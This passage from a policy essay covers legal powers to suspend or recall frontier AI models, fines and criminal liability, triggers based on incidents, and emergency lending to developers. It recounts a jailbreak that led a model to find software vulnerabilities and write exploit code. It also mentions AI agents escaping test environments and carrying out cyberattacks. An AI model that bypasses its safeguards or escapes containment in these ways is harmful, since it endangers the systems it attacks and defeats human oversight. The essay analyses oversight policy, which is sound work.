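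The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, published a markup of the blueprint that examines what each provision would take to put into practice. The institute points out that the evaluation would constrain developers only to the extent that CAISI had the capacity to keep up with them. Several duties depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint does not define, and there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement. Congress could override state laws immediately, while the federal replacement might take years to build.

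OpenAI's approach would put some pressure on companies, because one that released a model against published advice would alarm its customers and give future plaintiffs useful evidence. But according to the markup, the blueprint reduces liability for severe harm to a single principle, so it is hard to say how much a company would have to fear from those plaintiffs.

### Required changes, suspension and recall

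Officials seldom need to start by shutting a model down, because they can order the developer to make a change, such as monitoring its agents more closely, or restrict who may use the model and for what. A suspension switches the model off until the developer fixes the problem. A recall goes further and withdraws the model from people who already have it. Fines and criminal convictions follow a breach and are meant to deter the next one. They are a poor substitute for a stop order in an emergency, because a company can pay a fine and leave the model running.

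Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses faces a fine under Article 101. Before requesting measures against a systemic risk, the Commission must evaluate the model under Article 92 and find "serious and substantiated concern". The AI Office may discuss the problem with the provider before the Commission makes a request, and the Commission can make any commitments the provider offers legally binding. Article 93 has no faster procedure for emergencies, and an evaluation followed by negotiations could take months.

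A recall works only while the developer controls all copies of the model. When people use a model through the developer's servers, the developer can cut off everyone within hours. Once the developer has published the weights, anyone can download them, run them privately and pass them on. A regulator can order the developer to take down its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, but it cannot find every other copy, and users abroad may be outside its jurisdiction. The developer can release a repaired version, but users can ignore it or strip out its safeguards.

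In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA model on a file-sharing network, within about a week of Meta offering them to approved researchers. Copies kept circulating despite Meta's takedown requests, and a stop order would have been no more effective.

Requiring prior approval is easiest to justify for publishing a model's weights, because officials can later correct a wrongful delay but cannot undo a release. Developers can reasonably deploy a model that stays on their own servers without prior approval, provided that someone monitors it and officials can order a shutdown. Even then, a shutdown cannot undo what agents have already done or retrieve stolen weights.

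### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government wanted to stop a model but had no law designed for that purpose. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners, for defending their systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets around a model's safeguards. They used it to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

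At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The order took effect at once, and because Anthropic could not check its users' nationalities, it switched the models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the national security concern.

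The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives the government's version, as told by David Sacks. Sacks said that a trusted partner had shown the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused officials' request to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic maintained that the jailbreak had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic, which had a great deal of money at stake, later reported that in its own tests every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an exploit.

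Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes the best case for the government. If officials believed that foreigners could use the jailbreak to obtain dangerous capabilities, the cautious course was to suspend access first and settle the technical argument later. Any emergency power has to let officials act before they are certain, because they may act too late if they wait.

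The legal basis was much weaker than the argument for speed. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Such letters can be confidential and take effect without public consultation. Just Security notes that Commerce has used them fairly regularly to control exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. According to the National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, this was the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

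It is doubtful that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Fable users get answers to their prompts without seeing the weights or source code, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a rival can copy a model's abilities by training another model on enough of its answers. But the letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in a group of countries including Russia and China, yet applied the restriction to foreigners from everywhere. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which Rozenshtein takes as a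 sign that existing law did not clearly cover it.

A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order on these grounds, but the government and Anthropic settled their dispute first. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, about 100 according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless coding requests.

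Anthropic also promised to look for and report security risks and to work with the government on how it releases future models. Cybersecurity News (2026) reports that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic thus got its models back partly by accepting continuing obligations that no AI statute imposed.

The order was impressively fast, removing a product available to hundreds of millions of people within hours. But export law made officials restrict access by nationality, which had little to do with the danger. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users, an American criminal could have kept using Fable while foreign engineers at Anthropic lost access to the model they needed to repair. The order also set no public standard that other developers could follow. Rozenshtein reports that the government had no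 plans to restrict comparable models, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the decision. Officials may have acted in good faith, but the public could not tell because the letter was secret and stated no test.

OpenAI avoided a formal order. It made significant changes to its Sol model at the government's request before releasing it, according to Claims Journal, and both companies considered the demands excessive. Such informal requests are even harder to review than a letter, because there may be no document to challenge.

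### Stop powers designed for AI

Anthropic's draft federal bill would let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., to halt a model that posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts. NDTV's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Its Own AI Safety Bill To Lawmakers* reports that no other federal agency could suspend a model's development, release or internal use under the bill.

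Under this procedure, officials worried about Fable would have had to show a judge the Amazon report and explain how it could lead to a catastrophe. Anthropic could have presented its comparisons with weaker models. If those comparisons were right, the government would probably have lost. The procedure would protect developers well against government action based on a grudge or a misunderstanding.

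The draft bill would protect the public less well against a danger that is serious but not yet close. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, officials could have argued that a more capable group of agents might do enormous damage within a year, but a judge might not have called that near-term. Requiring officials to wait until a catastrophe is imminent also leaves little time for a hearing. The draft seems narrower than the framework Anthropic published in June, which would let the government block or reverse releases that failed testing. The Institute for Security and Technology compares that framework to aviation regulation because of this power. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the House FRONTIER Act would also let the government halt dangerous deployments.

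California's proposal would let state officials order an immediate shutdown, before a court ruled, if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. Governor Newsom's administration published it in November 2026 after consulting four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, and Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI regulation. According to UA.News, the order would stay in force during court review, though the developer could ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that would remove the threat, and lift the order once the danger passed. The state's emergency services office would then investigate what had happened.

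CalMatters adds that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system itself. Developers would have to show in advance that they could shut their models down, which is sensible because a company can't obey a shutdown order if it has never worked out how. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more capable AI, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). None of this is law yet, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with the legislature on "real shutdown authority".

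The main designs differ in who makes the decision and what they must prove.

| Design | Who can stop a model | What they must show | If officials do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's assessment and filing | Internet regulator | Little, since the company must satisfy the regulator | The public service cannot launch |
| AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | That the measure is necessary and appropriate | The model stays available |
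| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the developer | Not applicable | The developer may release after the deadline |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A near-term risk above the casualty or damage threshold | The model stays available |
| California's proposal | State officials, subject to court review | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control | The model stays available |

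California's version is the best suited to an emergency, but a single state is poorly placed to hold this power. A California order could cut off hospitals in Ohio or Germany, whose patients have no vote in California. A federal body could weigh those effects better, if Congress gave it an equally quick procedure.

### When a pause is worth its cost

A stop order has costs even when justified. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $500 billion in harm, so the expected harm is $5 billion. If a pause for more tests and repairs would halve that chance, it would prevent $2.5 billion in expected harm, and officials could justify delay costs of up to that amount.

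A developer with an annual turnover of $60 billion takes in about $2.3 billion every two weeks. If lost sales were the only cost, a complete two-week shutdown would just pass the test. But if the chance of catastrophe were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the same pause would prevent only $250 million in expected harm, which is about a day and a half of sales. The result therefore depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, which nobody can measure well.

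The calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. Customers might lose more from an outage than they pay for their subscriptions, especially a hospital with no replacement ready. People who never used the model could die in a catastrophe, and no later payment would put that right. A pause may do less good than expected if users switch to an equally dangerous rival, or more if what the developer learns also makes its next model safer. Officials would do better to estimate a range of losses and risks than to rely on one figure. Restricting only the dangerous use may achieve most of the benefit with much smaller losses.

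### Fines that a large company would notice

The AI Now Institute warns that penalties can become "little more than a budget line" for the biggest technology companies. Article 101 of the AI Act is meant to avoid this by letting the Commission fine a general-purpose model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The provider must have broken the rules intentionally or negligently, and it has a right to be heard before the Commission decides. Grounds for a fine include refusing access for an evaluation, giving misleading information and ignoring a measure requested under Article 93.

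California's current law creates a civil penalty that the state's attorney general can enforce (Office of the Governor of California, 2025). The maximum is $1 million per violation.

Suppose a company with a turnover of $60 billion could gain $500 million by skipping a required safety test and launching early. A fine of 3 per cent of turnover would be $1.8 billion, so the expected fine would exceed the gain only if the chance of detection were more than about 28 per cent. If fines were capped at $1 million, the company would gain at least $499 million even if the state were certain to catch it.

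If the regulator could also confiscate the $500 million, a company that was caught would lose $2.3 billion in all, and a detection rate of about 22 per cent would be enough. Confiscation would help even more against a small company with a large model. The start-up described earlier, with a $250 million training run and $10 million in revenue, could be fined at most €15 million under the AI Act.

Like the calculation about pauses, this one treats a very uncertain probability as known. It also assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum fine, which is rare for a first offence, and that managers care only about the company's expected profit. Managers may fear a scandal or a lawsuit more than a fine, or may expect to leave the company before it has to pay. Above all, the calculation compares the fine with the company's gain and ignores the harm to the public. A breach that earned a company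 $500 million could cause $50 billion in damage, and a company that went bankrupt would never pay for most of it.

General law can fill some of the gaps. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI to hold it liable for cyberattacks its agents had carried out. State officials had said the Hugging Face attack fell outside the reporting duty in the state's AI law, so a lawsuit may be California's only way to penalise such conduct. But the case could take years, and any ruling against OpenAI will concern old models.

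### Criminal liability

Australia plans to go further. After the Medicare breach, the government accepted a review's recommendation to make "egregious regulatory non-compliance" a crime, Mayger reports. It also accepted a proposed "failure to prevent" offence for companies that create a model and do not take reasonable steps to stop it from doing harm.

Britain and Australia have similar offences for bribery. A company can be guilty if someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the directors knew about the bribe. This kind of offence suits AI agents because a break-in could happen without anyone at OpenAI intending it. A prosecutor could ask whether the company had isolated its agents properly and monitored them.

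"Reasonable steps" is hard to define for AI. Companies have decades of experience with audits and payment controls that prevent bribery, but engineers still disagree about how to contain a capable agent. Unless the regulator publishes minimum standards, juries will decide with hindsight what a developer should have done. That could make honest engineers reluctant to write down their doubts, which would damage the reporting that regulators depend on.

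Criminal penalties are easier to justify for lying to inspectors, destroying logs or defying a stop order, because people know when they are doing these things. Since a company cannot go to prison, prosecutors would need the power to charge the individuals responsible. The AI Now Institute mentions debarment as another sanction. The FDA can ban a person or company, such as a researcher who falsified clinical records, from work it regulates. An executive who hid the result of a dangerous-capability test might fear a ban more than a fine paid by shareholders.

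### Silicon Valley Bank and preset triggers

A regulator can have all these powers and still not use them. In April 2023 the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision of Silicon Valley Bank, which had failed the month before. The bank had roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. In late 2021 supervisors found serious weaknesses in how it planned for a sudden loss of cash, and in 2022 they criticised its board and risk management. By August 2022 they had begun preparing a memorandum of understanding, an agreement that would have committed the bank to fixing its problems. They had not completed it when depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day in March 2023.

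The review blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had failed to understand how vulnerable the bank was. Staff described pressure to reduce the burden on banks, to gather more evidence before reaching a conclusion and to show that they had followed due process. Each of these aims is respectable, but together they encouraged officials to write another letter instead of giving an order.

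AI supervisors would have even more reason to hesitate. They would have less agreed science to rely on, and a wrongful shutdown would make news at once, while a disaster they prevented might go unnoticed. A legislature can reduce the temptation to hesitate by deciding in advance what must happen when a company crosses a certain line.

Since 1991, American banking law has imposed compulsory restrictions on a bank as its capital (the owners' money available to absorb losses) falls through a series of levels. Congress created this system, called prompt corrective action, after the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, when regulators let insolvent lenders stay open in the hope that they would recover, and the eventual losses grew. An undercapitalised bank must submit a plan to restore its capital and must limit its growth. If its tangible equity drops to 2 per cent of its assets or less, regulators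 generally have 90 days to put it into receivership or conservatorship, unless they document why another course would be better.

Silicon Valley Bank never set off these triggers. It counted as well capitalised until just before it failed, because accounting rules let it ignore about $15 billion of losses, nearly as much as its equity, on bonds it said it would hold to maturity. Preset triggers depend on accurate measurement, and there is no agreed measure of AI safety.

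Triggers for AI would therefore work best if they were based on events instead of scores. If an agent broke out of a test environment and entered another organisation's computers, the developer could be required to suspend that training run or evaluation until it had explained the escape and the regulator had agreed to let it restart. Other possible triggers are the theft of weights, a refusal to let inspectors test a model, and a missed deadline for an ordered repair. After the Hugging Face attack, a rule like this would have given someone outside OpenAI a say in when the company resumed the affected work.

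Companies would try to avoid the triggers. A developer might define an "escape" narrowly, or monitor its agents less so that it noticed fewer escapes. A trivial incident could also halt valuable work. Banking law deals with this second problem by letting officials depart from the rule if they record their reasons, and that would suit AI too. An official who wanted to do nothing would then have to sign a document saying so, which is harder than ignoring the case.

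### Free speech

American developers could challenge approval requirements and stop orders under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, in which the government prevents someone from speaking instead of punishing unlawful speech afterwards. They might see a rule against publishing model weights or offering access to a chatbot as a prior restraint.

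Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms and the text people produce with it, but not its weights. They discuss *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who needed a government licence to publish encryption software. A district court agreed with him that software could be speech. On appeal, the judges did not extend that protection to object code, which computers run but people cannot easily read. Weights are arguably even further from speech, since people don't read them to learn what their author thinks. But *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and a researcher who publishes weights for others to study has a better claim to protection than a company selling subscriptions.

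The case for regulation is strongest when officials base an order on what a model can do, such as take over a power grid's computers, and weakest when they base it on the opinions the model expresses. China's filing system shows how easily one review can cover both. A statute should therefore list the dangers that justify an order and exclude political content from that list. It should also treat scientific papers separately. Mark and Scher warn that a scheme for classifying AI research would face a much harder constitutional test than a licence for releasing models.

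Even if a court treated a model's release as speech, it could still uphold a carefully designed licensing system. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state film censorship board, the Supreme Court set conditions for such systems. The censor must prove that the restriction is justified and go to court promptly, and may hold up the film only briefly before a judge rules. By that standard, courts would be more likely to uphold a shutdown law if it required the state to bring its order to a judge within days than if it left the developer to sue.

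### Urgent orders and prompt hearings

The Constitution also forbids the government to take away liberty or property without due process, which normally includes a chance to respond. A company forced to withdraw its main product without warning has a strong complaint, and so do its customers. Mark and Scher consider due-process problems with an approval regime minor, but advise lawmakers to say clearly when a developer gains a right to its model. A company already selling a model has more to lose than one awaiting approval.

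Emergencies are a long-standing exception to the rule that a hearing must come first. In 1908 the Supreme Court let Chicago's health inspectors destroy food they believed was rotten without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards. In *FDIC v. Mallen* (1988), which is closer to AI regulation, the Court upheld a law that let regulators suspend a bank official charged with a serious crime before giving him a hearing. It accepted a procedure that could take up to 90 days, partly because an independent grand jury had already examined the evidence.

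A 90-day suspension would be very long for a model that rivals might overtake in three months. An AI statute could let officials suspend a model immediately but require them to give the developer their reasons and evidence within a day or two. The order would expire after 14 days unless a judge extended it. Federal courts already use a 14-day limit for most emergency orders they issue without hearing the other side. The judge could examine secret evidence in private and appoint an independent expert, since few judges can assess a jailbreak without help.

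A mistaken order would still harm developers for up to two weeks, and officials might sometimes fail to prepare a good case in time. But both sides would know the test, the deadline and who made the final decision. The Fable order lasted 18 days, and export law never required the government to defend it before a judge.

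## Emergency lending and whether it fits AI developers

A developer under a stop order loses sales but still has to pay its staff and rent its computers. If officials later clear the model, a sound company may have suffered badly for a precaution that protected everyone else. Sound banks that cannot raise cash in a panic have long been able to borrow from a public lender of last resort, usually the central bank. An AI body with a stabilising mandate might want a similar power to lend, but such lending depends on conditions that AI companies may not meet.

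### Bagehot's rule

Walter Bagehot, editor of The Economist, gave the classic account of emergency lending in *Lombard Street* (1873). He wrote that in a panic the Bank of England should lend to anyone who offers good security, as much as they ask for, at a very high rate. If the Bank turned away a borrower with good security, the news would spread through the money market within half an hour and add to the alarm. The high rate discourages people who only want to borrow as a precaution. Bagehot did not expect the Bank to make loans that would eventually lose money, and he thought it could refuse unsound borrowers without making the panic worse. Economists usually summarize this as lending freely, on good security and at a high rate, to firms that are solvent (they own more than they owe) but short of cash.

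Suppose a bank owes its depositors 100. It holds 20 in cash and has made loans worth 90, so it is solvent, with assets exceeding its debts by 10. The loans fall due over several years, and selling them today would raise only 60. If every depositor demands money at once, the bank can raise no more than 80. It pays depositors in full in the order they ask until the money runs out, and the last get nothing, so even someone who believes the bank is sound has a good reason to withdraw early.

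Now a public lender lends the bank 80 at 5 per cent and takes the bank's loans as security. The bank adds its own 20 and pays depositors all 100. When its borrowers repay their 90, it returns 84 to the public lender and keeps 6. The run has cost the owners 4, which the lender has earned as interest, and depositors have lost nothing.

The lender must value the security correctly, though. If the loans were worth only 70, the bank had assets of 90 against debts of 100 and was insolvent before the run began. The same public loan would still pay every depositor, but the lender would recover only 70 of its 80, so taxpayers would bear the loss of 10 that would otherwise have fallen on depositors.

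Thomson Hankey, a director of the Bank of England, called Bagehot's idea the "most mischievous doctrine ever broached" in banking. He objected to bankers relying on the Bank for cash after tying up their own money elsewhere. Economists now call this moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear the loss. Bagehot replied that the Bank already held the country's only large cash reserve, so nobody else could lend in a panic. When the finance house Overend, Gurney failed in 1866, the Bank advanced £13 million within days, used up its £5.8 million reserve and needed the government's help.

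Bagehot also complained that Parliament had never given the Bank this duty and that some of its directors denied the Bank had it. Firms therefore had to guess whether the Bank would help them in the next panic.

### The Panic of 1907

The United States had no central bank in 1907. The closest substitute in New York was the Clearing House, an association of banks that lent to its own members in a crisis. Trust companies competed with the banks for deposits, but most were not members. Moen and Tallman, in *The Panic of 1907*, estimate that trusts held cash worth about 5 per cent of their deposits, compared with 25 per cent at national banks.

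In mid-October two speculators tried and failed to corner the shares of a copper company, and depositors ran on the banks connected with them. The Clearing House examined those banks, declared them solvent and offered them loans, which calmed their depositors. But news had already broken that the president of Knickerbocker Trust, the country's second-largest trust, was an associate of one of the speculators, and its depositors had begun to run too. The Clearing House refused to help Knickerbocker because it was not a member. The banker J. P. Morgan sent a team to inspect the trust's books. According to Liberty Street Economics' *The Final Crisis Chronicle* (2016), after half a day the team could not be sure that the trust was solvent, so Morgan refused as well.

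Knickerbocker closed on 22 October. That day the interest rate on overnight loans to stockbrokers jumped from 9.5 to 70 per cent, and reached 100 per cent two days later. Other trusts sold assets at whatever price they could get. Morgan then began lending more generously to the surviving trusts and collected cash from other financiers to keep the stock exchange open.

Some historians see this as evidence in favour of private action. In *Before the Fed, J.P. Morgan WAS America's Central Bank*, Bruner (2026) argues that Morgan's auditors separated firms that were short of cash from firms that were insolvent, and that he stopped the panic in three weeks. On this view, refusing Knickerbocker was "tough love" that showed other companies they would have to prove they were sound. Bruner found no archival evidence that Morgan had caused the panic to punish his rivals. The magazine Financial History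 (2023) credits Morgan with seeing the threat before others did and organising bankers quickly.

Morgan acted quickly, but the rescue was only partly private. By Bruner's own account, the Treasury agreed to supply about half of the money and let Morgan decide who received it. Morgan's refusal to help Knickerbocker also looks less wise in hindsight. The trust reopened in March 1908 with $2.4 million of new capital, so it may have been closer to sound than he feared. Its closure had set off the worst of the panic, and American industrial output fell by 17 per cent in 1908.

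Morgan also had a stake in the outcome. During the crisis U.S. Steel, which he had helped to create, bought a competitor, Tennessee Coal and Iron, with President Theodore Roosevelt's assent. The purchase may have saved a brokerage firm that had borrowed heavily against the competitor's shares, but it also suited U.S. Steel. Morgan had no duty to rescue anyone. Knickerbocker's depositors had no right to a loan and nobody to appeal to, much like the organisations that Anthropic left out of its early access to Mythos Preview.

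Congress responded by setting up a commission on monetary reform. Its chairman, Senator Nelson Aldrich, drafted a plan for a central bank at a secret meeting with a Treasury official and three Wall Street bankers. The plan stalled in the Senate in 1912 because it gave private banks so much control. The Federal Reserve Act of 1913 kept much of the design but put a board chosen by the president in charge. Bruner regrets the change because he thinks it exposed the central bank to politicians who want it to finance government debt. But the change also let Congress use the bankers' technical knowledge without letting them decide whom to rescue.

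### American limits since 2010

The Federal Reserve has been able to make emergency loans beyond the banking system since 1932, when Congress added section 13(3) to the Federal Reserve Act. According to Wheelock's *Emergency Lending to Nonbank Borrowers*, the Fed made only 123 of these loans over the next four years, worth $1.5 million in total, and then none for about 70 years. In 2008 it used the power to protect the creditors of the investment bank Bear Stearns and the insurer AIG. Lending under the section peaked at $710 billion that November. The Fed lost nothing, but the rescues of individual firms were so unpopular that Congress restricted the power in 2010.

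The amended section limits emergency loans to programmes with "broad-based eligibility". A programme designed to save one company from bankruptcy does not qualify, and under the Federal Reserve's rules at least five firms must be eligible. The Treasury Secretary must approve each programme in advance. Borrowers must be unable to get enough credit elsewhere, and their collateral must be good enough to protect taxpayers from losses. The Fed has seven days to tell Congress who received the money and on what terms.

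Insolvent firms cannot receive emergency loans. The statute counts a firm as insolvent if it is in bankruptcy or a similar proceeding. The Federal Reserve's rule also excludes firms that have generally failed to pay their undisputed debts over the previous 90 days (Federal Reserve, 2015).

These limits rule out rescuing a single AI developer. A programme open to every frontier developer might have five eligible firms, but its purpose would have to be providing cash to the financial system, and a developer could collapse without threatening that system. Lending to developers for safety reasons would almost certainly need a new statute, and the 2010 conditions would be a sensible starting point for drafting it.

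### Whether a developer can suffer a run

Le Maux (2021), in *Bagehot for Central Bankers*, warns that people misread Bagehot when they ignore the British banking system he was writing about. An AI developer is very different from the banks in that system. It has no depositors, its shareholders cannot demand their money back, and most of its lenders must wait until their loans fall due. Customers can cancel their subscriptions, but this reduces the company's future income, not the cash it already has.

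Something like a run could still start among the people who finance AI. A company that spends more than it earns needs new money regularly, and an investor may refuse because he expects others to refuse. In the Axios article *OpenAI isn't too big to fail. It's bigger*, venture capitalist Paul Kedrosky said that a crisis at OpenAI could freeze the web of deals between AI companies.

In his November 2026 column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem*, Horowitz cites an International Monetary Fund estimate of the size of that web. Fourteen deals since 2023 involved about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, linked to $1.4 trillion in promised future revenue. He also cites a Reuters report on CoreWeave, a cloud company with about $50 billion of debt. The annual cost of insuring that debt against default had risen above 13 per cent of the insured amount.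 Horowitz is campaigning against bailouts and his figures are second-hand, but they suggest that lenders may panic first about the companies that borrowed to build data centres.

Even if investors deserted a developer, it would be hard to tell whether they had panicked. The bank in the example could have paid everyone if its depositors had waited. A developer that loses money every month gets poorer while its investors wait, unless its later models earn enough to cover the losses. Investors who refuse to put in more may have concluded that those models won't earn enough, and a central banker has no better way of forecasting the developer's profits.

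Commentators also disagree about whether one developer's failure would matter much. Albergotti (2025), in *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout*, sees no parallel between banks and technology companies, because failure is normal in Silicon Valley. Daleep Singh, a former US deputy national security adviser, told Axios that OpenAI's failure would spread through the industry as companies cut their orders for chips. Both could be right, since investors might lose a lot of money while most users switched to another chatbot within a day. A hospital that had built its systems around one model could not switch so easily, but it would need the service to keep running during a wind-down more than it would need the company to survive.

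### What a developer could pledge as security

Computer chips are the most obvious collateral, and they already back billions of dollars of loans. Singh pointed out that this collateral loses value if demand for chips drops. Bagehot could assume that securities which were good in ordinary times would be good again once the panic passed, but chips might never recover their value because newer ones replace them every year or two.

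Leicht is more optimistic about these assets in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail*. He expects that someone would use existing data centres and chips even without OpenAI, although at a lower price. He gives this as a reason the government would not need to rescue the industry, but it should also reassure a lender a little. Suppose a developer pledges chips that cost $10 billion and would now sell for $6 billion in ordinary conditions or $3 billion in a slump. A cautious public lender would lend no more than $3 billion against them, and only if no other creditor already had a claim on them.

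Model weights are poor collateral, even though they may be the most valuable thing a developer owns. A lender can turn them into cash only by selling them, and it could not responsibly sell a model that safety officials had just declared dangerous. Even harmless weights lose value quickly when rivals release something better. Morgan's team could not value a trust company in half a day with its books in front of them, and a central bank would probably do no better with a set of weights. The best collateral for it to accept would be money that reliable customers already owe the developer under signed contracts.

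### Dangerous models and shortages of cash

Even a developer with excellent security could have a problem that no loan would solve. A loan can save a sound bank from a run because it removes the reason for fear, which can ruin the bank on its own. Lending money to an AI developer wouldn't make its model any less dangerous if the model can help someone make a biological weapon. Bagehot's test of solvency wouldn't screen out such a developer either, because the abilities that worry officials may also make the company very profitable.

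Central bankers and AI oversight officials should also respond to uncertainty in opposite ways. Hesitating in a panic can make it worse, so lending generously is often the cautious policy for a central banker, whereas an official who is unsure whether a model can escape its developer's control should be slow to let it run.

Money can help indirectly by paying for tests, repairs and better protection of the weights, but it can also pay for the next training run. An emergency loan to a developer with a dangerous model could therefore increase the danger unless the lender controlled how the company spent it.

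### Credit during a stop order

Emergency lending fits AI developers best when a safety measure causes the shortage of cash. A public lender could offer credit to a financially sound developer that has obeyed a stop order. This is an inference from central banking, and nobody appears to have published a proposal for it. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026) may come closest. It recommends catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. Those bonds would help cover the cost of a disaster, whereas this credit would pay a developer's bills while officials tried to prevent one.

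Suppose a developer earns $60 billion a year, half of it from one model. Officials suspend that model for 18 days, as long as the Fable 5 order lasted. The developer loses 18/365 of $30 billion, or about $1.5 billion. If it borrows that amount for a year at 10 per cent, it pays $150 million in interest, so the suspension costs it about $1.65 billion. The loan lets the developer pay its staff on time, but it still bears the whole loss and has a strong reason to avoid another order.

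A company this large could probably borrow $1.5 billion from a bank. Public credit would matter more if the developer were small and had only one product, or if the order deterred private lenders. Public credit would suit only short suspensions. After 180 days, the large developer would have lost nearly $15 billion in sales, and the lender would have to consider whether the company was still solvent.

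Emergency lending might benefit the regulator as much as the developer. Officials may hesitate to issue an order that could bankrupt a company, and managers who can pay the bills for a month have less reason to press for an early restart. But the lender should count only on the developer's other $30 billion of revenue for repayment. If it relied on revenue from the suspended model, it would want officials to lift the order in order to be repaid. For the same reason, the body that issues stop orders should not be the lender.

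Moral hazard would remain, because a developer that could count on public credit might spend less on preventing dangerous flaws. The high interest rate would help reduce this risk, and the law could also cap the loan at a few weeks of lost revenue, forbid the developer to spend it on new training runs, and exclude developers that had hidden a flaw from inspectors. Officials would seldom know within 18 days who was to blame, so the lender might need a right to demand early repayment if an investigation later found misconduct.

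It would be simpler to require large developers by law to keep enough cash to survive a month's suspension. In this example, they would need about $2.5 billion to replace the lost sales. The developer would pay for its own protection, with no public money at risk. Public credit would then be worth considering only for smaller firms that could not afford such a reserve.

### The OpenAI backstop dispute

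In November 2025, OpenAI caused an argument about a very different kind of public support. Its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told the Wall Street Journal that a government guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more, as quoted in DQIndia's *Does OpenAI thinks the government need to backstop the future?*. Asked whether she meant a federal backstop for investment in chips, she answered "Exactly", Common Dreams reported. Within hours she wrote on LinkedIn that OpenAI was not seeking a backstop for its infrastructure and that the word "backstop" had muddied her point.

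The next day David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. He said the country had at least five major frontier companies and that if one failed, others would take its place, according to Dataconomy's *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal* (2025). Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman distances OpenAI from data center bailout talk*.

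Senator Elizabeth Warren was not reassured, and in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published later that month, she suggested that OpenAI might be deliberately entangling itself with the government and the economy so that officials would have to rescue it. Leicht doubts that a bailout was the main aim. He argues that OpenAI gains just from seeming too big to fail, because investors feel safer and politicians become reluctant to withdraw their support. If he is right, moral hazard can begin before the government promises anything.

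Friar's description of a guarantee was accurate, and it shows why taxpayers should be wary. Suppose a developer buys chips for 100. Without a guarantee, lenders might put up 60 and the owners 40. If the chips fall in value to 70, the owners lose 30 and the lenders can still get their money back. With a guarantee, lenders might put up 90 and the owners 10. After the same fall, the owners lose 10 and taxpayers lose 20. If the chips rise to 130 instead, the owners gain 30 before interest in both cases, but with the guarantee they have risked 10 instead of 40.

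An investment guarantee of this kind pays out when a company has misjudged its market, whereas a safety backstop would pay out only because officials had stopped a model to protect the public. Cheap guaranteed debt also helps companies develop AI faster, while credit during a suspension makes it easier for officials to stop them. A struggling developer might welcome a stop order as a way to get a public loan, so the lender would have to examine the company's finances from before the order, perhaps with something like the Fed's 90-day test of unpaid debts.

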